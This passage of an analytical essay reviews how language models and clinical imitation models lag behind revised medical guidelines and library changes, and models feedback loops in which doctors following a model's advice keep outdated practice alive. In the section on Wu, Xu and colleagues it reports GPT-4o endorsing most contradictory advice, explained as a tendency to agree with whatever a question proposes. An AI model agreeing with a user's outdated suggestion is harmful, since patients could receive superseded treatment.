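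Accuracy fell gradually as guidelines got newer, in roughly a straight line on both sides of each model's training cutoff, with no sharp drop at the cutoff. Guan and colleagues suggest that newer guidance appears less often in the training text, which fits the counts from OLMo 2's corpus. Guidelines also tend to follow trials, so text from before the cutoff may already describe a treatment that a committee endorsed only afterwards.

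### Poor recall of past guidance

Guan and colleagues found that language models were less accurate on older guidelines than on current ones, which suggests that the models are not simply stuck in the past. They named the year of the older guideline in the question, so that the outdated option became the correct one. Across the models, accuracy on the older guidelines was only 25% to 54% of accuracy on the current ones. In one comparison, GPT-5's accuracy was 79.7% on the current guidelines and 37.7% on the older ones.

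The team also took recommendations that had changed exactly once and asked the models, for every year from 2000 to 2026, whether they agreed with the old version and with the new one. A model that dated the guidance correctly would switch from the old version to the new in the year of the revision. GPT-5 did so for 3.6% of the recommendations. For 78%, its answers had no coherent pattern and often changed back and forth between neighbouring years. For 13%, it accepted only the new version in every year. There was no recommendation for which it accepted only the old version throughout. The sample was small, apparently 55 recommendations judging by the percentages, but all five models in this test were more likely to hold consistently to the new version than to the old.

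Models seem to favour whichever version of a guideline their training text discusses most, with only a weak link between a recommendation and its year, rather than being frozen at some past date. The new version of a guideline revised in 2010 has had many years to replace the old one in that text, while the old version of one revised in 2024 may still dominate. This would explain both the falling accuracy on newer guidelines and the poor recall of older ones.

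On this account, models would usually lag behind new guidance, since a later model trained on later text would give the newer version more weight. A lag is less worrying than a freeze, but the account is a guess about causes based on the pattern of answers. Even a few weeks' lag could do harm when guidance changes suddenly, as when a drug is withdrawn.

### Supplying the new evidence

An obvious remedy is to let the model look things up. Vladika and colleagues added the abstract of the first PubMed search result to each MedChangeQA question. All five models they tried scored higher against the current verdicts, by 3 to 16 points on a 100-point scale, but none got above 43. This search was crude, and a real system would look at more than one abstract.

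Guan and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 more elaborate help by connecting each model to ToolUniverse and to Biomni, two systems that can search the medical literature. They report a change of between −3 and +14 points, a range that combines results from two different tasks.

| Model and search system | Current guidance | Older guidance |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 with ToolUniverse | −1.2 | +3.6 |
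| GPT-4.1 with Biomni | +1.1 | +2.2 |
| GPT-5 with ToolUniverse | +5.6 | +14.1 |
| GPT-5 with Biomni | −3.2 | +5.9 |

Search helped every time with older guidance, where the models had the most to gain. For current guidance, it made little difference and sometimes made the answers worse. In a failure that the team examined closely, the search found the right guideline, with the current recommendation, but also returned web pages that conflicted with it, and the model answered wrongly.

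Wu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing and Mitigating Medical Knowledge Drift and Conflicts in Large Language Models*, found another way supplied evidence can mislead a model. They took 195 recommendations from current HIV and diabetes guidelines and wrote a contradictory version of each to stand in for outdated advice. They then placed both kinds in 4,290 short patient scenarios and asked seven models to judge the advice. GPT-4o endorsed 90% of the current advice but rejected only 39.5% of the contradictory advice, less than the 50% expected from random guessing.

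The team invented the outdated advice, so GPT-4o could hardly have learned it from an old guideline. A tendency to agree with whatever the question proposes explains the result better. If a doctor asks whether an old habit is still acceptable, a model with this tendency may answer yes even if its training data contain the newer advice.

Adding passages from the guidelines made all the models more likely to endorse current advice. But two of the smaller ones, Ministral-8B and Llama-3-8B, became worse at rejecting a version altered to contradict it. Llama-3-8B's rate of contradicting itself rose from 45% to 70%. It fell to 26% when the researchers also trained the model to prefer the current recommendation over the altered one.

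### Recognising a revision and applying it

These experiments test together whether a model can find the right evidence and whether it can use it. Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026) tested only the use of evidence in *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*. Their test, ChronoEvo, contains 1,709 revisions of individual recommendations, extracted from the guideline histories that Guan and colleagues had assembled. The model receives the clinical topic, the earlier recommendation with its year, and supporting text from the updated guideline, and must write the updated recommendation.

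Zeng and colleagues tested 14 models. GPT-5 graded each answer yes or no on whether it reflected the direction of the change, whether it was clinically consistent with the new recommendation, and whether it included every clinically important part of the revision.

| Model | Recognised the revision | Clinically correct | Fully applied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 90.8% | 80.2% | 58.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 94.0% | 83.0% | 63.2% |
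| MedGemma-27B | 94.1% | 82.6% | 60.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 97.2% | 89.2% | 75.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.0% | 91.6% | 77.9% |

GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model from 2026 and the strongest of the 14, recognised nearly every revision but fully applied fewer than four in five. Within a model family, larger models generally scored somewhat higher, but the gap between recognising and applying revisions didn't narrow by a statistically reliable amount. Medical training didn't remove the gap in MedGemma either.

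The dexamethasone result shows how applying only part of a revision could hurt patients. A model that recommended the steroid for everyone in hospital with Covid-19 would have changed its advice in the right direction, but it would also have recommended the drug for patients who needed no oxygen, whom it did not help and may have harmed. A model frozen before the trial would have avoided that error, but it would also have failed to recommend the drug for patients on ventilators, some of whom it could have saved.

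Old guidance accounts for at most about a quarter of the failures in Qwen3-4B, the small open model that Zeng and colleagues studied in most detail. The model wrongly kept superseded guidance in 5.9% of its answers and mixed incompatible old and new advice in 4.5%, while 41.5% of its answers fell short of full application. Common errors included missing details, dropped conditions, and the wrong strength of recommendation or group of patients.

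The type of revision made some difference. When a guideline replaced one recommendation with another, Qwen3-4B recognised 94.5% of the changes and fully applied 41.1%. When a guideline withdrew a recommendation without replacing it, the model fully applied 72.0%. Across all twelve types of revision, differences were statistically significant for keeping old content but not for full application. The model kept old content in 3.0% of cases where the guideline had added something new, and in 10.7% where it had changed the strength or certainty of existing advice. Altering part of a recommendation is presumably harder for the model than adding a new one.

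Zeng and colleagues then instructed Qwen3-4B to give the new evidence priority over the old recommendation. The share of answers that kept old guidance fell from 5.9% to 4.3%, and the share that were clinically correct rose from 80.2% to 82.6%. Full application rose from 58.5% to 59.3%, a difference that could be due to chance. These small changes suggest that attachment to old guidance was not the main problem.

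An orthopaedic surgeon and a cardiac surgeon also graded 300 of the answers without seeing GPT-5's grades. They found that 92.3% recognised the revision and 52.0% applied it fully, whereas GPT-5 had judged that 57.3% of the same answers applied it fully. Of the 144 answers they considered incomplete, they judged 61 clinically wrong. The other 83 left something out but were consistent with the new guidance.

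The test may make the gap look worse than it would be in a clinic. The instructions asked for a direct and concise recommendation, but an answer had to include every clinically important component to count as full application. Longer recommendations were harder to apply in full. Nobody gave the same task to doctors, so there is no human figure to compare with 77.9%. The rate of clinically wrong answers is more worrying, because the strongest model still got about one recommendation in twelve wrong when the question included the relevant evidence.

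### Training a model on the changes

Developers can train new guidance into a model instead of supplying it with each question. Huang, Quan and colleagues (2026), most of whom work at the Chinese technology company Xunfei Healthcare, tried this with American cancer guidelines in *Dense Clinical Contrasts Enhance Medical Knowledge Updating in Large Language Models*. They asked Qwen3-4B whether each current recommendation was correct. Whenever the model rejected one, they recorded the answer it preferred and its explanation of the difference. Another language model turned these disagreements into exam questions, and clinicians reviewed samples of them.

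The team wrote the same material in four formats and trained a separate copy of the model on each. The extended matching question, which medical schools also use, worked best. It presents several short cases with one shared list of possible answers, so the student has to work out why an answer that fits one patient does not fit the next.

They tested the trained models on 1,992 real cancer cases, where the task was to work out the stage of the disease, or how far it had spread. Accuracy rose from 57.6% before the training to 64.8% with matching questions, and to between 61.5% and 62.7% with the other formats. Two methods that let the untrained model look up documents reached 59.6% and 60.0%. GPT-5.4, a far larger model without this training, reached 65.1%.

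A gain of seven points is useful, but it is doubtful how much of it comes from replacing old guidance. The model's preferred answers did not have to come from an earlier guideline, so some of them may just have been mistakes. Accuracy rose by 7.9 points on cases where the staging rules had changed in at least three successive revisions, and by 6.3 points in the large remaining group with fewer changes. Practice on cancer cases would probably help both groups, and it seems to explain most of the improvement.

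Huang and colleagues found that a model can score worse on an outdated test after it learns current guidance. They ran the updated models on MedGUIDE, an older test, and had experts compare its answer key with the latest guidelines. For liver cancer, 92.2% of the questions still agreed with current guidance, and accuracy rose from 63.1% to 82.1% after training with matching questions. For the most common form of lung cancer, only 43.8% of the questions still agreed, and accuracy fell from 32.7% to 23.2%, partly because the key counted superseded answers as correct. A developer who trusted that test would have rejected the update, much as a hospital might reject a model whose advice was more current than its doctors' practice.

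### Race in the kidney formulas

Laboratories estimate kidney function from a blood test, using a formula that includes age and sex. Until a few years ago, the standard American formula also included race. The 2009 version multiplied the estimate by 1.159 for Black patients. This could affect who got a new kidney, because American patients can start accumulating waiting time for a transplant when their estimate falls to 20 or below. A Black patient whose estimate was 18 without the multiplier would have had an estimate of about 21 with it.

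*Critical Appraisal for Racial and Ethnic Equity in Clinical Prediction Models Extension* notes that the race term made Black patients' kidneys look healthier than they were, which can delay referral and transplantation. In July 2020 two American kidney organisations set up a task force, which worked for ten months. The task force recommended that every laboratory in the country switch immediately to a 2021 formula that leaves out race, according to *Kidney Function Assessment in African American Patients*.

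Two years after the switch, Omiye, Lester and colleagues asked four commercial chatbots nine questions about kidney function and other matters where doctors have held false beliefs about race (*Large language models propagate race-based medicine*, 2023). All four gave race-based answers at least some of the time, and the same question could get different answers when the researchers repeated it. Such inconsistency is to be expected from models trained on a mixture of old and new text. The companies have since replaced all four models, so the results describe chatbots as they were in 2023.

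The old formula poses a different problem for models trained on recorded decisions. *Enhancing end-stage renal disease outcome prediction* describes a model that predicts kidney failure from data for 2009 to 2018. Its developers mainly used the 2009 formula because doctors had based their decisions on it, then repeated the analysis with the 2021 version. Developers can recompute an estimate if the records contain the blood results, but they can't recompute the referrals that doctors made, or failed to make, because of the old one. A model that imitates those referrals would continue to assess Black patients as healthier than they were, even if it received the corrected estimates. A language model at least has access to the arguments for dropping the race term.

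### Outdated calls in computer code

Programming offers a cleaner test because software developers record exactly when guidance changes. Programmers call functions from shared libraries, whose developers regularly replace old functions with better ones. Developers mark an old function as deprecated to show that programmers should stop using it. The function usually keeps working for a time, but a later release may remove it.

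Language models learn to write code from programs of all ages, so they often suggest deprecated calls. *Don't Use a Cannon to Kill a Fly* (2025) cites an early study in which GPT-3.5 did so in 37.4% of its predictions. The paper also cites research which found that programmers eventually replaced only 22% of the deprecated calls in their code, so the models are partly reproducing what programmers do.

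Liu, He and colleagues (2026) give an example of this mixture in *What Was Once Learned May Need to Be Unlearned*. They had a model complete the same piece of code five times. One completion used a deprecated function for measuring distance, one used its official replacement, and three solved the problem in other ways. They then tried eight methods of making small coding models drop deprecated functions, and found that a function was considerably harder to remove if its developers had deprecated it after the model's training cutoff. Presumably the training text for such a function contains only ordinary use, with no warnings and few examples of the replacement. A model trained on hospital records from before a reversal is in a much closer situation to this one.

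Giving models the new instructions has much the same result in programming as in medicine. In *When LLMs Lag Behind*, Ashik, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models on 270 changes made to popular Python libraries after December 2023, using only models whose training data ended before then. With a short description of the change, the models made some use of the update in 74.6% of their programs, and 42.6% of those programs ran. With the full documentation, the figures rose to 92.9% and 66.4%. Together, these last two figures imply that about 62% of all the programs both used the update and ran.

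Here too, reliance on the old version explains only a small part of the failures. Ashik and colleagues sorted the failures that remained after they had also asked the models to reason step by step and check their own code. In 195 of nearly 3,000 programs, the model had not adopted the change, and only 16.4% of those 195, about 32 programs, relied on the old function alone. In another 781, most of the failures, the model had adopted the change but the program did not run, often because it passed the wrong arguments to the new function. Some of those arguments may have been left over from the old version, so old code probably influenced more than 32 programs.

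These were fairly old models, but *LibEvoBench* (2026) reports a similar problem in newer ones, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. For older releases of a library, the models were nearly as accurate on functions that had changed as on stable ones, but their accuracy on changed functions fell towards the latest releases. Stating which version of the library the programmer was using made little difference, because the models changed their answers but lacked the knowledge to change them correctly. Guan and colleagues saw something similar when they put the year of a guideline into a medical question. *LibEvoBench* tested the models without their extended reasoning modes, so programmers who use those modes may get better results.

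A program can work and still use outdated functions. *Environment-Aware Code Generation* (2026) scored programs by two standards. The strict one accepted only current functions, while the lenient one also accepted deprecated functions, which still worked but which the libraries' developers wanted people to stop using. When the task was to move existing code to a different version, the method that did best by the strict standard scored 50.0% on it and 80.5% on the lenient one. So about 30 of every 100 programs worked but used deprecated functions.

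If a program calls a function that has been removed from a library, it stops with an error, and a programmer, or a model that can run its own code, can fix it within minutes. A deprecated function still gives the right result, perhaps with a warning that few people notice. Most superseded treatments are like deprecated functions. They seem to work, as the compression stockings did on the stroke ward, so nothing in the doctor's records looks like a mistake.

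## When the model's advice enters the records it learns from

The argument's fifth premise is that once experts follow the model, their later decisions repeat its advice. In the dexamethasone example, a model that the hospital retrained every June caught up after a year when doctors decided for themselves, but never caught up when they all took its advice. Real doctors accept some suggestions and reject others, so the premise has to hold somewhere between these two extremes.

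The model suggests a treatment, the doctor accepts or rejects it, the hospital records what the patient received, and the next version of the model trains on that record. Ordinary records show that a doctor prescribed a drug, but rarely whether the doctor thought of it or accepted a suggestion, so training treats an accepted suggestion as new expert judgement.

### The loop in numbers

In this hypothetical example, a new treatment replaces an old one at a hospital. Let f be the share of decisions in which the doctor follows the model's recommendation, whatever the doctor would have chosen alone. In all other decisions, doctors adopt the new treatment at once. The hospital retrains the model every year on the previous year's records. Let u_n be the share of patients who get the new treatment in year n, with u_0 = 0.

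If the model recommends each treatment as often as doctors chose it the year before, then:

u_n = (1 − f) + f × u_(n−1), which gives u_n = 1 − f^n

With f = 0.8, 20% of patients get the new treatment in the first year, 36% in the second and 49% in the third. The share passes 90% in the eleventh year. The patients who miss out add up to f + f² + f³ + … = f / (1 − f), which is four years' worth of patients. The harm is the same as if every doctor had used the old treatment for four more years and then switched.

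A tool that shows only its top suggestion recommends whatever most doctors did the year before. With f = 0.8, the new treatment gets 20% of patients in the first year, so the model recommends the old one again and uptake stays at 20% indefinitely. The new treatment stays in the minority whenever f is above one half.

| Share of decisions that follow the model (f) | Advice in proportion to last year's practice | Advice to do what most doctors did last year |
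|---|---|---|
| 30% | uptake passes 90% in year 2 | 70% in year 1, then 100% |
| 60% | year 5 | stays at 40% |
| 80% | year 11 | stays at 20% |
| 95% | year 45 | stays at 5% |

The choice of training records also affects how quickly the new treatment spreads. With f = 0.8 and proportional advice, 46% of patients get the new treatment in the tenth year if the hospital retrains on all its records, including one year from before the change. If it retrains on the latest year alone, 89% do.

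So far the independent doctors have ignored everyone else, which is a generous assumption. If half of them instead do what their colleagues did last year, the share of decisions that repeat old practice rises from 80% to 90%. Uptake then takes 22 years to pass 90% under proportional advice and stays at about 11% under majority advice. This version is probably closer to a real ward, where junior doctors learn the local habits.

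### How often doctors follow advice

Everything in the table depends on f, which is easy to confuse with the rate at which doctors agree with the model. Suppose 100 doctors each choose between an old and a new treatment, and 20 of them would choose the new one without advice. The model recommends the old one in every case, and 16 of the 20 choose the new one anyway. Doctors then agree with the model in 84 cases, but this overstates their reliance on it, because 80 of those doctors would have picked the old treatment regardless. The advice changed only 4 of the 20 decisions it could have changed, so f is 20%. A log of accepted suggestions doesn't show which decisions the advice changed. To measure f, a hospital would have to withhold the advice from some doctors at random and compare the two groups' decisions.

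Evidence is mixed on how readily doctors follow advice from software. They dismiss a large share of the drug-safety warnings that prescribing systems show them, but radiologists in reading experiments have accepted wrong suggestions that they believed came from AI software. Less experienced radiologists did so more often.

Doctors probably accept an imitation model's advice more readily than a warning. A list of likely orders saves typing and resembles what a colleague would have done, while a warning requires a busy doctor to stop and reconsider. So I would not expect f to be the same across a whole hospital.

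 It should be high for routine orders that nobody thinks about much, and low for a treatment that was on the news that morning.

### Models retrained on records they have influenced

Adam, Chang and colleagues (2020), in *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare*, simulated this loop with 31,269 intensive-care stays from the Boston hospital that had changed its record software in 2008. Their models predicted death, which is an outcome label, but advice can affect outcome labels too. If the model wrongly predicts that a patient will die, a doctor who trusts it may offer only palliative care, and the patient then dies. The simulation changed the record of each patient wrongly predicted to die from survival to death, then trained the next version on the altered records.

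When the model's advice did not enter the training records, a model updated every year did much better than one left unchanged since 1997. When the advice did enter the records, the unchanged model did better. In another run, a simple model's AUC hardly changed while its false alarms rose with each update, so a hospital that watched only the AUC would have missed the increase.

The simulation's results depend on how much it assumes doctors trust the model. When doctors followed the model in 50% to 90% of cases instead of always, false alarms rose more slowly. Adam and colleagues also tried letting trust fall as false alarms rose, since earlier experiments had found that people adjust their trust to the accuracy they observe. That slowed the feedback loop for one type of model but not for another. The simulated doctors judged the model by its results on the original records, where the second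 type looked better after each update, so they trusted it more.

Retraining on the latest year alone was among the worst choices in the simulation but the best in the illustration above. In the simulation, the old records were correct and the new ones were contaminated, so keeping the old ones steadied the model. In the illustration, the old records were the problem. A developer who doesn't know whether practice should have changed can't tell which situation applies.

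This was a worst case, as the paper acknowledges, because it assumed that every patient whom a trusting doctor wrongly gave up on would die. In *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools*, Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2022) called such assumptions unrealistic and studied a model that works. The model warns that a patient is in danger, the staff act, and the patient survives. The record then pairs dangerous test results with a good outcome, and the next version learns to underestimate the danger of such results.

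The team used records from Mount Sinai in New York and from the Boston hospital, and assumed that acting on the model's correct warnings saved 5% of the patients concerned. After one round of retraining, the AUC for predicting deaths in intensive care fell from 0.82 to 0.74. Specificity, the share of survivors whom the model correctly clears, fell from 0.44 to 0.27. Averaged over all the rounds, the fall in specificity was smaller, from 0.60 to 0.48. Performance levelled off after two or three rounds.

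That is a large effect for so few rescued patients, and part of it may come from the simulation's other assumption that 1% of the patients the model had correctly cleared would die of neglect. If one patient in ten normally dies, those extra deaths could make up about one in twenty recorded deaths, and the model would have to raise many more alarms to catch them. Vaid and colleagues say that retraining harms the model even without neglect, but their headline figures include the neglect deaths.

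One model can also spoil the records used to train another. In a 2023 study in the *Annals of Internal Medicine*, Akhil Vaid and his colleagues simulated a tool that predicts kidney injury and then trained a new model to predict deaths. Of 1,074 deaths in the new model's training records, 404 had followed a kidney injury. When the first tool prevented half of the injuries it correctly predicted, 185 of those deaths disappeared from the records, and the new model's specificity fell from 0.63 to 0.54.

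In one of the two simulations, the loop confirms the model's mistakes, and in the other it erases the evidence that the model's warnings were correct. An imitation model has a simpler problem, because its training data leaves out what happened to the patient. Each suggestion a doctor accepts becomes a training example in favor of making it again, whether the patient recovered or died.

### Predictions that make themselves true

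A harmful model can look accurate without any retraining. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of radiotherapy for patients with end-stage cancer. The treatment has side effects, so a hospital decides to reserve it for the patients likely to live longest. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from tumour growth rate. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so the hospital stops treating them. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital has withdrawn it from the patients it helped.

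In a made-up example, a hospital gives everyone radiotherapy, and 70% of patients with slow tumours and 50% of those with fast tumours survive six months. Radiotherapy makes no difference to survival in the slow group, but without it only 30% of the fast group survive. Once the hospital starts using the model and stops giving the fast group radiotherapy, twenty more in every hundred of those patients die. If the two groups are the same size, the model's AUC, which measures how well it separates survivors from non-survivors, rises from 0.60 to 0.70.

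van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that this can happen under fairly ordinary conditions, and in their numerical experiments the AUC of a harmful model could rise by more than 0.1. A rising score can also be good news. If nobody had received the treatment before, and the model gave it to the patients with the better outlook, a higher AUC would mean that those patients were now doing better still. The proofs cover a simple case, with one yes-or-no feature and a hospital that used to treat either everybody or nobody, and the paper contains no patient data.

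Calibration, the match between predicted and actual frequencies, does get worse in the radiotherapy example. The model predicted 50% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, but the hospital now sees 30%. The paper proves that, in this setting, a model that stays calibrated after the hospital starts using it either changed nobody's treatment or changed it only where the treatment made no difference. A hospital might therefore take good calibration as proof that a tool is useful when the tool has had no effect on patients.

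Calibration gives no such signal for an imitation model, because doctors who follow the model's advice make its predictions come true, as in the lock-in version of the dexamethasone example.

### Copying in a changing world

Anthropologists studied a version of this problem long before anyone trained a model on hospital records. In *Does Biology Constrain Culture?*, Rogers (1988) imagined a species, the snerdwump, whose environment changes from time to time. Some snerdwumps learn for themselves which behaviour suits the current environment, at some loss of fitness. Others copy a random member of the previous generation.

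Let b be the benefit of behaving correctly, c the share of that benefit which finding out uses up, p the share of copiers, and u the chance that the environment is reset at random in a given generation. Those who find out for themselves gain b(1 − c), whatever the others do. A copier's behaviour goes back through a chain of other copiers to somebody who once found it out. The chance that this happened τ generations ago is p^(τ−1) × (1 − p), and the chance that nothing has been reset since is (1 − u)^τ. Once the environment has been reset, the old information is worth no more than a guess. Adding up all the possible chains, and taking copying to be free, a copier gains:

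b × (1 − p)(1 − u) / (1 − p(1 − u))

If b = 1, c = 0.5 and u = 0.1, finding out for oneself is worth 0.5. Copying is worth 0.90 when only 1% of the population copies, because nearly everybody has fresh information to copy, but 0.08 when 99% copy. The two are worth the same when eight-ninths of the population copies, and Rogers expected natural selection to settle there.

At that point the average snerdwump does exactly as well as it would if nobody could copy. This result became known as Rogers' paradox, because one would expect copying to help, as it takes less effort than learning alone. Copiers do well only while others still learn for themselves, and their success reduces the number who do. *The Evolution of Social Learning Strategies* (2009) describes copiers as information scroungers, who get information with little effort but risk it being out of date.

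*Revisiting Rogers' Paradox in the Context of Human-AI Interaction* (Collins, Bhatt and Sucholutsky, 2025) adds an AI system to a simulation of this kind. In a population of 1,000, people could investigate for themselves, which succeeded about 63% of the time after a penalty for investigating, or copy the AI without a penalty. The AI adopted the population's average behaviour. The best behaviour had a 1% chance of changing at each step. In the long run, the population understood its world neither better nor worse than it had without the AI.

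Hiding the AI whenever it was less reliable than a person's own investigation reduced reliance on it but did not change the long-run level. The level rose when people looked at the AI's answer and investigated for themselves if it was wrong, though it rose less in a world that changed very fast. With an AI that is right 58% of the time, someone who does this ends up right about 84% of the time. This calculation assumes that people always recognise a wrong answer. A doctor on the stroke ward could not have done so, because nine patients in ten stayed free of clots even though their stockings were useless.

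The simulation also covers people who lose their own skills. When each use of the AI cut a person's chance of investigating successfully by a tenth, the population ended up worse off than one that checked the AI's answers without losing any skill. Letting people choose a human teacher, at a higher cost, kept the population's level high because people learned to avoid the AI that weakened their skills. It is unclear whether doctors would notice that they were losing a skill.

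Both models leave out the important fact that, in medicine, outdated advice harms the patient rather than the doctor who follows it. A snerdwump suffers when it copies outdated behaviour, which is why some snerdwumps always go back to finding out for themselves. Doctors feel much less pressure to change. On the other hand, hospitals do not need one doctor to investigate for every eight who copy. A trial such as NICE-SUGAR can inform every intensive-care unit in the world, and researchers run trials because it is their job, however many doctors follow a model. Rogers' result is therefore less worrying for medicine than it first looks, provided that somebody still reads the trials.

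### The lock-in hypothesis

Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* that language models can lock a whole population into a false belief. In their mathematical model, N − 1 people and one AI system try to estimate an unknown number. Each person keeps making noisy measurements, and the AI combines everybody's beliefs and reports the result. Each person treats that report as independent evidence, although it includes their own earlier opinion, so they count that opinion twice. The AI then learns from the updated beliefs, and the cycle repeats.

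Let λ₁ be the weight the AI gives to each person's stated confidence, and λ₂ the weight each person gives to the AI's. The group never settles on the true value if:

(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1

New measurements still matter below that threshold. Above it, confidence from the feedback loop grows exponentially while evidence from new measurements builds up only steadily, so the measurements stop mattering. With 100 people, weights just above 0.1 are enough to cross the threshold.

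Whether a popular AI system locks its users in depends on how the system combines their opinions. If it averages them, so that λ₁ is 1 / (N − 1), the number of people cancels out and the condition for lock-in becomes λ₂ > 1, meaning people would have to give the AI more weight than its stated confidence warrants. Qiu and colleagues note that trust tends to fall as groups grow, so a large N doesn't automatically satisfy the condition.

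They also ran a simulation in which a small language model played 100 people with opinions on four topics from a Reddit debating forum, such as whether population decline is good for the young. Another copy played an authority that summarised the group's views and reported them back. In the example they show, opinions that started in two camps were almost identical after 200 rounds. The researchers had told the simulated people how much to trust the authority, so the result shows that the mechanism can work but is weak evidence of how real people behave.

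The paper's evidence from real users comes from WildChat, a collection of conversations with GPT models. After new versions were released, the variety of concepts in users' messages dropped suddenly and stayed lower, although in some cases it grew over time. The paper presents this as the first real-world evidence of such a loop. The evidence is suggestive at best, because a new version can also attract different users or tasks, and people who write about fewer things do not necessarily believe anything false.

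### What can break the loop

The most obvious way for practice to change is for doctors to override the model, and under majority advice they need to do so only briefly. If doctors choose the new treatment in more than half of all decisions in a single year, the next version recommends it and the remaining doctors follow. Publicity like that dexamethasone received would probably be enough to produce such a year, but a slow rise in antibiotic resistance might never do so.

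Differences between hospitals also help practice change, if developers pool the hospitals' records and no single model dominates the market. Suppose two hospitals are the same size. One doesn't use the model, and all its patients get the new treatment in the first year. At the other, 80% of decisions follow the model, so only 20% of patients get it. Overall, 60% of patients get the new treatment, and the model changes its advice. If nine out of ten hospitals use the same model, the overall figure is only 28%, and the advice stays the same.

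A model trained elsewhere can even speed up a change in practice. An imitation model trained on records from Australia and New Zealand, where the units studied did not use intensive insulin, would have advised American units against it. One trained on the American records would have brought the practice to Australia, so the benefit depends on which units' records the model was trained on.

Within one hospital, there is less to gain. Suppose that doctors deciding without the model take up a new treatment at ten percentage points a year, and that 30% of decisions follow a model that recommends the majority choice. For eight years, uptake is lower than it would have been without the model. In the ninth, the model starts recommending the new treatment, and uptake reaches 93% instead of 90%. New guidance is more likely to spread quickly through tools whose developers write it in by hand, or through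 language models that can read the guideline.

### Whether anyone has seen lock-in

None of these studies observed doctors who kept using a superseded treatment because a trained model recommended it. Adam and colleagues, like Vaid and colleagues, used real hospital records but simulated both the advice and the doctors' response to it. Researchers tested the Pennsylvania and Stanford imitation models on past records, so the doctors in those records could not have followed the models' advice.

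The first half of the loop exists outside simulations. *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission* describes the fourth version of SPARRA, a risk score for patients in Scotland. General practitioners can already see the third version's scores and may act on them, which the developers list as a practical problem in building the fourth. The score predicts admissions rather than doctors' decisions, and the developers describe the effect as potential.

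The closest thing to an observed case of lock-in is the persistence of tight glucose control after an American quality programme made it a measure, though no machine learning was involved. It shows that a standing recommendation can persist after the evidence no longer supports it. The comparison is imperfect, because a hospital has to report on a quality measure but can ignore a model.

Lock-in would also be hard to recognise. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* describes how difficult it is to judge a deployed model when its alerts prompt treatment and the standard of care is changing at the same time. To show that a model had held practice back, researchers would need to follow similar hospitals with and without it through a change in the evidence.

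## Updating an imitation model

The argument's fourth premise is that an imitation model does not learn from outcomes, so only further expert decisions can correct it. The first part follows from the training formula. The second is doubtful, because developers can also write a rule that overrides the model, change the labels on old records or switch off a suggestion. They can do any of these before most doctors have changed their practice. Retraining is the usual remedy, however, and it does have to wait for that change.

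### How much old data to keep

A hospital that retrains its model has to choose how far back the records should go. Older records add cases, which makes the model's estimates less noisy, but they also describe how doctors used to decide.

Take a single decision, such as whether to give a certain antibiotic to a certain kind of patient. The hospital sees N such patients a month. Doctors currently choose the antibiotic for a share p of them, and that share has been moving by d a month. If the model learns the average over the last n months, it goes wrong in two ways. The average of Nn yes-or-no decisions varies by chance, with a variance of p(1 − p)/(Nn). It also lags behind current practice by about dn/2, because the average record is n/2 months old. The expected squared error is therefore about:

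p(1 − p)/(Nn) + (dn/2)²

The first term falls as n grows and the second rises. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best window:

n³ = 2p(1 − p)/(Nd²)

With p = 0.5, 100 cases a month and a drift of one percentage point a month, n³ is 50, so the best window is about 3.7 months. The typical error, the square root of the sum above, is then about 3 percentage points. It would be 5 points with one month of records, 6 with a year and 18 with three years.

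| Cases a month | Drift a month | Best window | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 point | 1.7 months | 1.5 points |
| 100 | 1 point | 3.7 months | 3.2 points |
| 10 | 1 point | 7.9 months | 6.9 points |
| 100 | 0.1 point | 17 months | 1.5 points |
| 10 | 0.1 point | 37 months | 3.2 points |

Even within one hospital, common decisions need a shorter window than rare ones. With the half-life of about four months that worked best at Stanford, the average record is nearly six months old, as it would be in a flat window of nearly a year. By the formula, that would suit a decision with 100 cases a month and a drift of about 0.2 points.

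Developers can also combine models trained on windows of different sizes. *Drift-Aware Variational Autoencoder-based Anomaly Detection with Two-level Ensembling* (2026) describes a program that looks for unusual data. After the data changed, the version trained on the latest 2,000 records recovered more slowly than the one trained on the latest 100, but ended up more accurate. The developers therefore chose a group of models with windows of 1,000 to 3,000 records.

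The formula requires the developer to know d, but nobody knows in advance how fast practice will change. In *An Adaptive Algorithm for Learning with Unknown Distribution Drift*, Mazzetto and Upfal (2023) call that requirement unrealistic and give an algorithm that doesn't need d. It starts with the newest record and keeps doubling the window until the longer and shorter windows give results that differ by more than chance would explain. They prove that its error is within a constant factor of the best window's error, though the constant may be large.

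The proof assumes that the records are independent of one another. Doctors who follow a model's advice break that assumption, because their decisions depend on the earlier records used to train the model. If all doctors followed the advice, their decisions would look perfectly stable, and the algorithm would keep adding older and older data.

### Noticing that a model is out of date

Hospitals have long relied on user complaints to learn that a model needs attention, according to *Sustainable deployment of clinical prediction tools* (Davis, Embí and Matheny, 2024). Complaints come mainly from users who disagree with a tool, so doctors who accept an outdated suggestion are unlikely to report it.

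Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, tried an automatic alternative on the records of 143,049 patients admitted to general medicine wards at seven Toronto hospitals between 2010 and August 2020. Every 24 hours, their model estimates whether a patient will die in hospital within the next two weeks, so it learns from an outcome label. Because deaths take time to occur and to reach the records, the team wanted a warning of harmful data shifts that did not depend on them. They tested whether the model's predictions for earlier and later patients had the same distribution.

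The test detected differences between academic and community hospitals, and changes in how often one hospital ordered BNP and D-dimer, blood tests used to look for heart failure and clots. After those changes, the model's AUC for patients with respiratory disease was 0.12 lower. The test did not flag two hospitals' switch to a more sensitive version of the troponin blood test for heart damage. It also found no shift for the Covid-19 period as a whole, although it flagged April 2020.

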